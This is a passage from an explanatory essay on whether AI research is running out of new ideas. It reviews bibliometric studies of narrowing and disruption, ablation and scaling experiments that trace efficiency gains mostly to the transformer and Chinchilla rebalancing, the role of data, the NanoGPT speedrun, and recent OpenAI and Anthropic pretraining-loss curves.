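This makes corporate money a less likely explanation, although public money can follow success too. But the second peak in new ideas was lower than the first. AlphaFold introduced few new concepts outside a small group of computational researchers. It mainly revived dormant ones by solving structures that had resisted every earlier method. If a successful method can bring abandoned ideas back into use, it does more than use up the supply of ideas. The number of new ideas rose a third time from 2024, but nobody has established why.

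### Is convergence just ordinary science?

The philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", working out the details of a shared framework. On this view, it isn't alarming that thousands of researchers concentrate on the most productive method. It may even be efficient, since they can share tools and build on one another's results.

Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient, but they are concerned about whether a field keeps enough variety to build its next method. They argue that a field can do this while pushing its current method hard, and that whether it does depends on institutions such as peer review, hiring and promotion. One example is a rule at several large conferences that people who submit more papers must also review more. In their simulation, the rule led reviewers to favour topics close to the tastes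 of the most prolific authors. The simulation gave those tastes much more weight than a paper's quality, so it shows how the rule could narrow a field, but not how much it has done so.

Given this reply, evidence of concentration alone is not enough. Lu and colleagues would also need to know how much variety a successor method requires, which nobody has measured. Comparing many fields could help, if those that kept pursuing more of their alternatives also found new methods sooner. For now, the argument is a good reason to fund unfashionable research, which costs little compared with the largest training runs, but a poor basis for forecasting when discoveries will stop.

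### A narrowing that began earlier

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that computer science has narrowed, but their results make the transformer seem less likely to be the cause. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, they analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers in five disciplines. For each year from 2015 to 2025, they compared the technical terms in random pairs of papers from the same discipline, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they have no terms in common.

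The table gives the yearly change in the average distance, in thousandths. A negative number means that papers became more alike.

| Discipline | 2015–2022 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | −1.86 | −1.13 |
| Mathematics | −0.16 | +0.25 |
| Physics | −0.27 | −0.12 |
| Health sciences | −0.18 | −0.66 |
| Life sciences | −0.15 | −0.52 |

Computer science narrowed about seven times as fast as physics before 2022. The narrowing was almost linear, was already under way by 2015, and slowed slightly in the last few years. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute it to researchers gathering around deep learning and, later, generative AI. This steady pace fits a gradual response to the events of 2012 better than a sudden break in 2017, and there is no sign that exhaustion sped up after ChatGPT. However, the two studies use different papers and measures, so both findings could be correct for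 their own data.

The change is also small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance between computer science papers fell by about 0.016 in ten years, and two randomly chosen papers still have very few terms in common. Some of the fall may be due to changes in format. In biomedicine, most of an apparent loss of variety disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed standard wording about licences and authors' contributions. Computer science papers have also become more uniform in structure, with 30% now containing at least eight of the usual sections, up from 5%.

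Other sciences may narrow as they adopt AI, whatever happens to discovery in machine learning. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Researchers who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by 4.63%. AI-assisted work moved towards the subjects with the most data.

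### Research effort and results

Economists usually look at effort and results instead of topics. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two numbers:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Its best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping up the same pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s, so each researcher's contribution halved roughly once a decade. The paper reports falling productivity in every industry, product and group of firms it examines.

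Chips still improved exponentially during that period because companies hired enough people to make up for the decline. A similar decline in machine learning would mean each advance took more effort, but progress would slow only when laboratories could no longer increase their effort fast enough.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. They followed patenting by all US firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research spending had risen. But firms' growth, adjusted for growth in their patents, had fallen. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas might just be harder to sell.

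The disagreement is partly about what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues measure ideas by the growth they produce, so a good invention that a company fails to sell lowers measured productivity. Fort and colleagues count patents, although companies can file more patents without inventing anything better. Counting papers in machine learning has the same problem, because researchers can each publish more papers without finding more underlying methods.

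### Whether new work still replaces old work

In 2023, Park, Leahey and Funk, in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, used citations to estimate how often new research makes older research unnecessary. If later authors cite a paper but ignore the work it built on, the paper has probably replaced that work. If they cite both, it has probably added to it. The score, known as the CD index, is

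CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, B the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite only its references. Suppose that F is six, B is two and R is eight. The score is then 4/16, or 0.25. The highest possible score is 1 and the lowest is −1.

Park and colleagues scored the disruptiveness of about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, usually over the five years after publication, and found that the average fell steeply. In a replication that Wu and colleagues list, covering 51 million papers, the average fell from 0.134 in 1945 to 0.001 in 2016. But the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed roughly constant, and their share fell because the number of other papers and patents grew. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) found that the number of highly disruptive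 patents has increased since 1980, particularly in information technology. The number of highly disruptive works matters more than their share for forecasting how many new methods will appear per year.

The main criticism concerns papers listed without references. Such a paper scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because it has no listed references for later papers to cite alongside it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, checked 100 of these papers and found that 93 did have references that the database had missed. The share of such entries fell over time, so better record-keeping could look like a loss of originality. When Holst and colleagues removed these entries, the decline in scores disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

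Park and his co-authors replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They removed all the disputed papers from their critics' data and still found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also pointed out that a fifth of the critics' sample was not research, including 456 "For Dummies" guides. Of the 100 papers Holst and colleagues had checked, 48 were in the database used in the original study, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. *Nature* published versions of both arguments in August 2026. By then the critics had chosen a milder title, listed by Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2026), in which such errors "can partially drive" the decline.

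Longer reference lists can also lower scores even if research is as original as ever, because an author who cites a hundred papers is more likely than one who cites ten to include both a new paper and its sources. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that this distorts the trend. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, their analysis suggested that disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reject the index altogether in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*.

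Some decline probably remains after these corrections, but its size is very uncertain. Wu and colleagues collected 105 studies, most of which report a decline, including some based on patent text, products and music. Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote this inventory. Many of the studies share an index or a database, so they amount to far fewer than 105 independent results.

AI is one of the exceptions. In one study of 646,100 AI papers, disruptiveness fell from 1950 to 2014 and then rose as deep learning took over. Another study found that AI patents had become less disruptive over the past two decades. Many discoveries could explain the rise among papers, but a single sweeping one would also produce it, because researchers who had switched to deep learning had little reason to cite the methods it replaced. The index can show that a field has changed direction, but not how many discoveries caused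 the change.

### Ideas and the chips they need

Publication records can show which ideas researchers discuss, how widely their attention is spread and how quickly they abandon older work. The records are a poor guide to capability, which can rise without any new idea, as it did with GPT-3. Systems also improved rapidly while computer science research was narrowing.

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that the same compute that improves systems also influences which ideas survive. She used the term for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example was neural networks, which ordinary processors handled badly. Graphics chips, designed for video games, were very good at the matrix multiplications that neural networks require. In 2012 a team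 at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did similar work with a handful of graphics chips.

Hooker worried that the success of today's networks would make it harder for different ideas to succeed. Chip companies now design their products around the operations those networks use, so an unusual idea may run slowly and look worse than it is. Her example was capsule networks, an image-recognition design from Hinton's group that tries to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. Some of the design's operations ran poorly on existing chips, which made it expensive to test at large scale.

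Her argument suggests a more concrete cause for Lu and colleagues' mechanism, which is that researchers may abandon alternatives they cannot afford to try. It also makes their count of dead ideas less alarming. Abandoned ideas remain in the published record, and a different kind of chip could make them practical decades later, as happened with neural networks. A forecaster looking for early signs of a successor to the transformer should therefore watch for changes in hardware as well as new words in abstracts.

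## Experiments that trace efficiency gains to their sources

Unlike publication records, experiments can measure how much each idea improved machine learning systems. Researchers train one network with an idea and another without it, then compare how much compute each needs to reach the same performance. If many ideas each contributed a substantial share of past gains, the rate of discovery has probably been high. If one or two contributed most of the gains, Lee's count looks more accurate.

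### Measuring an idea in compute

The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. If an old design needs 6 × 10^20 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 2 × 10^20, the new design has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. If a better training method then halves that to 10^20, its gain is 2, and the two improvements together have a gain of 6.

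The gain of 3 may hold only at that scale. Suppose the developers want a lower loss, which the old design needs 6 × 10^22 FLOP to reach. If the new design needs 2 × 10^22 FLOP, its gain is still 3. If it needs only 6 × 10^21, its gain has grown to 10, and the improvement is scale-dependent. In that case, the smaller experiment alone would have underestimated the gain at the larger scale by a factor of more than three.

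### The estimate from past models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated total progress from the results of 231 existing language models on standard collections of text. They fitted variants of the formula

L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

where L is the loss. N_eff and D_eff are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, each multiplied by a factor that grows at a constant rate every year. The formula therefore treats a newer network as if it were larger and had read more text than it really had. The fitted growth rates imply that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, that amounts to a gain of about 22,000.

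They then added a separate term for transformers and estimated their compute-equivalent gain at 7.2, with a range from 3.3 to 45.7. Because gains multiply, shares of the total have to be calculated with logarithms, and log 7.2 is about 20% of log 22,000. Other improvements would then account for the remaining 80%, which favours the view that there were many discoveries. Progress also showed no clear slowdown after 2018, although it should have slowed if the transformer had been the main source of gains.

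There were reasons for doubt from the start. Ho and colleagues point out that no gain as large as 22,000 appears anywhere in their data. Their formula also gives the transformer almost the same gain at 10^22 FLOP (6.6) as at 10^25 (7.2). If the transformer's real advantage grew with scale, much of that growth would be counted as progress over time. Versions of the formula in which the scaling exponents could change over time fitted nearly as well, so the data could not show whether the gains depended on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later estimate based on benchmark scores, also had too little data to test for scale-dependence and assumed there was none.

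Anson Ho has since become more sceptical of his own figure. In a newsletter for Epoch AI, he accepts that the formula wrongly treats all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, who raised this objection, argues that this assumption could have made the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

### Removing components one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler alternative, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They also adjusted the learning rate, which scales each change to the weights, for every version.

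| Component | What it controls | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Where the network rescales its signals | After each block | Before each block | 1.87 |
| Optimiser | How training updates the weights | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 |
| Positional encoding | How the network represents word order | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function | The simple function each unit applies | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 |
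| Learning-rate schedule | How the learning rate falls during training | Inverse square root | Cosine | under 1.05 |

None of these changes doubled efficiency, and their combined gain was smaller than the product of their separate gains. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of them at once (all except the optimiser), they measured a combined gain of 1.33×, compared with 3.55× from multiplying the separate gains. For the whole path from an LSTM to the modern transformer, they measured 7.9×, compared with 21.7× from multiplication.

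They attribute this to how well the parts of a modern network suit one another. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so swapping only the engine would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The size of this effect is uncertain, because another interpretation of the same experiments gives 2.7 instead of 1.33. Under either interpretation, the changes made to the transformer after 2017 gained little at this scale.

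Including other studies' estimates for better data, better tokenisers and mixture-of-experts, another design change, brings the total efficiency gain to about 76-fold. The earlier estimate of 22,000 is 290 times larger, so either it was badly wrong or something important happens at larger scales.

### Gains that grow with compute

To find out, Gundlach and colleagues trained each kind of network at a range of sizes and fitted a scaling law to the results. After they subtracted a floor of 1.9, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for a modern one. Setting the modern transformer's loss equal to the LSTM's and solving for compute gives a gain proportional to

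C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

where C is the transformer's compute. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The experiments covered the beginning of this rise. The transformer had a gain of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. The two transformers, by contrast, had such similar exponents that Gundlach and colleagues treated the gap between them as constant. Even that small difference, if it persisted, would nearly double the modern version's advantage over a millionfold increase in compute.

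A second scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake in how developers split a fixed compute budget between model size and training text. OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws favoured size, but Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 estimate implied that size and data should grow in equal proportion, which they demonstrated with a model called Chinchilla. By their rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-3 should have been trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, not 300 billion. The two rules give similar results at small scales, but the error wastes more compute as budgets grow.

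Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the compute of a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better tokenisers, many minor ideas or an error in the exponents could explain the rest. But the transformer's share has risen from a fifth to almost three quarters, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%. The rebalancing was a better way to use the transformer rather than a new method.

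### Why the baseline matters

The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year. If developers had kept one transformer design and only enlarged it, their models would still have seemed to gain from better algorithms every year when compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute.

Gundlach and colleagues calculate this for a series of mixture-of-experts models. These are transformers split into many sub-networks, or experts, of which only a few process each token. The series gains about 63% a year in efficiency when measured against LSTMs, but its gain over ordinary transformers stays constant at a factor of 2, which is a growth rate of zero.

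This removes one of the better arguments that there were many discoveries. If the transformer's advantage kept growing as companies spent more, efficiency gains would not have slowed after 2018. Efficiency can therefore grow exponentially even when researchers discover almost nothing new. In that case, the trend would slow if compute stopped growing.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and GPT-3 has about six thousand times as many. The estimate for 2023 extends the measured curves by roughly five orders of magnitude, an extrapolation Ho calls heroic. Gundlach and colleagues tested the estimate by making the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% wider or narrower while keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP. The estimated total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The two scale-dependent changes still supplied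 most of the gain each time, so their large share of the gain is a more reliable finding than its total size.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap, but tuning is unlikely to explain all of it, since Droppo and Elibol also found a steeper curve for the transformer in their work on speech.

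The transformer may also not have been the only design that could have delivered these gains. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models with up to 7 billion parameters to compare a standard transformer with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM. The xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same compute across almost five orders of magnitude. It also needs much less compute on long texts, because its compute grows in proportion to their length, while that of attention grows with the square. But researchers developed xLSTM years after the transformer. The two designs share features such as parallel training and alternating types of layer, so the important discovery may have been broader than attention.

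The estimate for mixture-of-experts is probably too low. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two studies that estimated the gain at 7x and 20x and found that it grew with compute. Using 7x instead of 2x would raise the total gain to about 11,800x and lower the transformer's share from 72% to 63%. There would then be three large changes instead of two, which is still few.

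All of this evidence concerns language. Ho and colleagues note that in image recognition, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, fell by a factor of 44 by 2019, before the Vision Transformer existed. Image recognition therefore made substantial progress without the transformer, the change that produced the largest gains in the language results.

The experiments also cover no methods introduced after 2023. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 language models released up to March 2025. Between early 2023 and late 2024, improvements shared by all developers raised scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by 7.5 points. Over that period, the compute behind the best-scoring model in their data grew about 5,000-fold. They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

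Private methods mattered more in smaller models, where some companies were up to 61 times as efficient as small developers. Important discoveries could therefore be missing from the published record, but this study provides little evidence that they were driving progress at the frontier. But its method assumes that extra compute has the same effect in every period, so it would attribute some of the benefit of a scale-dependent discovery to compute.

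### Better data or better designs

Developers have also improved the text that models learn from. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains much of the progress forecasters credit to algorithms, though he offered little detailed evidence.

Two researchers tested the idea in September 2026. They collected a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models using combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select useful pages from a far larger collection. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than on loss, because a model's loss depends on the text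 it has to predict.

At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and better recipes gave only 3.7. The recipe figure agrees well with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that designs have improved by less than a factor of ten since the transformer. When both changed together, efficiency rose by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. This combined gain is again smaller than the product of the separate gains, which is 44.

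The researchers warn against concluding that model research hardly mattered. Large training runs fail in ways that small ones do not. Signals inside the network can grow out of control, and chips can run out of memory. Much of the work on model design removed such obstacles, which made it possible to use more compute but did not make small models more efficient.

The data gain may also shrink with scale. Filtering out poor text helps a small model because its capacity is limited, but a large model can absorb far more text, and strict filtering may leave it with too little training data. The measured gain also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a 2020 dataset that includes patents and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on OpenWebText, probably because such documents help little with multiple-choice questions about everyday English.

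Some of the improvement came from using data better. In a later post, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach notes that GPT-2 was probably trained on the same text about ten times, while recent replications train once on a larger body of text. He suspects that higher-quality text improved efficiency only two- to fourfold over the period.

Better data is hard to classify in the argument about discovery. Each improved dataset may contain many small ideas about what to keep, but most recent datasets select from the same archive of web pages. If selection is the main source of progress, the material to select from will eventually run out, unless text written by models can replace it. However, Ho observes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent designs do.

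### What "algorithmic progress" includes

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that forecasters use "algorithmic progress" to cover several different things. He estimates that changes to the core learning method, apart from the transformer and the settings needed to use it well, have improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten since 2018. Other work lets models handle longer texts, improves their data or keeps the chips busy. Gains from keeping chips busy are limited because no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity.

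Analysts can also easily count the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the difficulty of connecting them cuts utilisation from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then restore it to 60%, someone could call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who assumes 60% utilisation has already included it in the growth of compute. Byrnes suspects that such double counting partly explains a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, which would compound to a factor of about 16,000 over seven years. However, Amodei may have meant only the current rate, and may have included better data.

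As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open-source model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, software that uses the chips better for 2.5, and data for 8. The total comes from real prices, but the split is a guess, and Byrnes has never trained a language model. Still, the example shows that training can become much cheaper without a major discovery.

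His last category, the most important for counting discoveries, covers changes that let models do new things, such as handle images or reason step by step. These changes hardly show up in measures of training efficiency, so the transformer's 72% is a share of the gains in pretraining efficiency, not of all improvements since 2012.

### Seventy-seven records

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR (2026) used the coding agent Claude Code to help classify every record by the origin of its main idea.

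| Origin of the idea | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or software library | 6.7 |
| Adapted from existing work with significant changes | 3.0 |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6 |

On a log scale, inventions supplied about a seventh of the improvement. Shallow or moderately difficult changes produced a 21-fold improvement out of the 31-fold total. For instance, one contributor gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released software tool for attention.

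Inventions became more common as the contest went on. They accounted for one of the first 20 records and a third of the rest. Contributors apparently started with ideas others had published, then had to think of more themselves. They kept finding new ideas, but these increased speed much less than the borrowed ones had. The one early invention was Muon, an optimiser that developers later used in large Chinese models such as Kimi K2.

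The contest doesn't measure how quickly the whole field makes discoveries, because some of the ideas used in it were invented elsewhere. The record also omits failed attempts, and sorting ideas into categories involves judgement. METR warns that tricks for a model with 124 million parameters may not work at a thousand times that size. Gundlach finds no idea among the records that clearly depends on scale, but contestants had no reason to look for one because the model size and target were fixed. Even an advance as important as the transformer could fail to set a record if its benefits appeared only in larger models.

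### Large improvements that look small at first

The original transformer could have lost a similar comparison. In Droppo and Elibol's experiments, the LSTM did better than the transformer among small speech models, so a laboratory that tested only at that size would have had good reason to keep the LSTM. Their exponents imply that each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplied its efficiency relative to the LSTM by about 1.5.

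Small tests can also overstate the benefit of an idea. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) report in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that the advantage of the best new optimisers, including Muon, fell from a factor of 1.4 in models with 100 million parameters to 1.1 in models with 1.2 billion. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) report in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* that later work, which adjusted the settings properly for each size, found a steady gain of about 40% for Muon. Researchers who compare several model sizes can therefore still mistake the effects of poor tuning for the effects of scale.

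Chen and colleagues have themselves found further scale-dependent improvements. One is to start training with a shallower transformer and copy some of its layers partway through to make it deeper. The gain over a standard transformer rose from 1.30 at 10^18 FLOP to 1.55 at 10^20. A run with eight times the compute of any in the original fit did slightly better than predicted, with an estimated gain of 1.8. They project a gain of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP.

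In a simpler variant, the network rescales its signals and adds back an earlier representation of the text. This also improved the exponent, but the improvement vanished when the researchers reused the standard transformer's settings, so others could easily have tried the same idea and discarded it.

These results show that the transformer's exponent can be improved, but the improvements are modest. The gain from adding layers during training grows by about 9% with each tenfold increase in compute, whereas the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew by about 140%. Both changes modify the transformer, so they are derived advances and not yet a successor.

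At least for language, the concentration of past gains supports Lee's view of history better than the view that discoveries arrived steadily. But it is a poor basis for predicting a plateau. A new design might only equal the transformer at 10^20 FLOP but improve on its exponent by the same proportion as the transformer improved on the LSTM's. At 10^26 FLOP, around the size of the largest training runs of 2025, that design would match a transformer trained with about 200 times as much compute. Nobody knows whether such a design exists, but finding one would outweigh dozens of improvements like those in the speedrun, and a forecaster who extrapolated from those improvements would not predict it.

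The chance of finding the next major method may depend on compute. Forethought argues that larger budgets make scale-dependent improvements easier to recognise, because their advantage eventually becomes too large for poor tuning to hide. Even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM today. Larger experiments may also reveal useful ideas that have no visible effect in small ones. If so, a halt in compute growth would stop developers from getting more out of their existing methods and make the next one harder to recognise.

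## Whether measured capability has levelled off

Pretraining loss is a good first measure to check for a plateau. As Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, it has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

### OpenAI's loss record

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models stayed nearly flat from GPT-4 until late 2025, then dropped below 0.8 in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) measured the change in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had published figures for 13 models, and they fitted two joined straight lines to them, leaving out an internal model. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

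OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs began at a loss of 0.76. Getting there from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would have taken nearly seven years at the slower rate and just under one year at the faster rate. On this measure, pretraining has not levelled off.

The sevenfold acceleration is less certain, because the steep line covers less than ten months and the gentle one averages two very different periods. Most of the fall in loss before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with very little in the two and a half years after that. The record looks more like two drops separated by a plateau than two steady rates. Sood and colleagues found the same pattern in lamps and optical discs. From GPT-3.5 to the 0.76 model, loss fell by an average of roughly 0.06 a year, well under half the new rate.

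The next year or so should help show which description is better. In the post that released the figures, Pachocki predicts further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in five or six months at the rate since February, but in twelve to sixteen months at the long-run average.

Even a flat curve would be hard to interpret. Pachocki expects progress on loss to slow as models approach the lowest achievable loss, which is unknown, but he expects each small improvement in loss to bring a larger increase in intelligence. He may be right, but OpenAI could also use this argument to explain away a real plateau.

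### Why the loss fell in 2026

OpenAI attributes more of the drop to long-term research and compute than to automation. Pachocki's post gives no breakdown and mentions no new technique, so outsiders have had to infer the causes from other evidence.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that public information already explains most of the drop. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Around March 2026, close to METR's break, came a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then use its spare compute for one or more larger runs. Five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months, so there was time.

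This is a reconstruction from scattered hints, but it agrees with OpenAI's own explanation and does not assume that the pace of research suddenly changed. If it is correct, OpenAI's researchers kept improving their methods during the flat years, and the improvements appeared together in a finished model. The timing of large training runs can produce a cluster of advances even when researchers are not coming up with ideas any faster.

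Compute played a part in the apparent pause. GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released in early 2025, had a loss of 0.876 while the company's other models stayed near 0.90. Larger-scale pretraining still lowered loss during this period, but OpenAI was mostly not doing it.

Help from AI is a weaker explanation for the start of the drop. Pachocki writes that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models, so its influence falls near the end of the curve. It could become much more important later.

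The curve's shape may also be partly an artefact. Zvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern, which Zvi doubts but accepts is possible. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a tokeniser with about twice as many tokens in its vocabulary. Longer tokens are harder to predict one at a time, so loss per token can stay flat while a model improves. That may have hidden some progress in the flat years, but it can't explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again. The test text is also OpenAI's own code, so training on a higher proportion of code would lower the loss without improving the model much at anything else.

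Microsoft tested its own model, MAI-2 Base, on the same text with the same tokeniser and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6. This makes a pure artefact unlikely. Either other developers can also reach such losses, or the two companies share whatever made them possible.

The loss record doesn't show how much of the drop came from new ideas, which is what matters most for the rate of discovery. Better text may account for a good deal of it, since Patel and Han (2026) found in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that better text had contributed more than better model recipes up to 2025. Separating the causes would require training OpenAI's designs from 2023 and 2026 at several sizes on the same data, which only OpenAI could do.

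### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was replying to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree not to go below certain losses until they can monitor their models better. Anthropic's loss also falls over time, from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. Only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

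Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post. The largest training runs in the industry had probably passed that level a year earlier. Anthropic's recent progress therefore can't have come simply from larger runs. Better designs, better data and reinforcement learning could all have contributed, but only better designs would clearly suggest new ideas about how to build a network.

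Kaplan objects to a limit based on loss mainly because it ignores reinforcement learning. To show how much such a limit leaves out, he compared each model's loss with its score on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined capability score.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

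The first three models have practically the same loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. The difference is smaller among Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

GPT-4.5 scored ten points more than GPT-4o, so lower loss was still worth having. But o3 scored much higher again without it.

### Reasoning models as a second method

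The scores of the reasoning models o1 and o3 are the best evidence in these records that a second method arrived while progress from the first was slow. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o, but at the lower rate the 22-point gain between them would have taken almost four years.

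Epoch AI tested this more carefully in its April 2026 study of four capability measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, including a straight line, an exponential and a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, then checked how well each predicted the following six months. On the three measures that accelerated, the best predictor was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

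Several curves with continuous acceleration predicted nearly as well, so the data do not rule out a gradual change. The label "reasoning" also covers three changes that developers made around the same time: more reinforcement learning, having models write out their intermediate steps, and more compute for each answer. Epoch AI could not separate their effects.

People who expect discoveries to keep coming predicted roughly this sequence, with one method taking over as another slowed. But reinforcement learning may have helped cause the slowdown in pretraining. OpenAI was short of chips, and may have neglected pretraining because reinforcement learning offered larger gains from the same chips.

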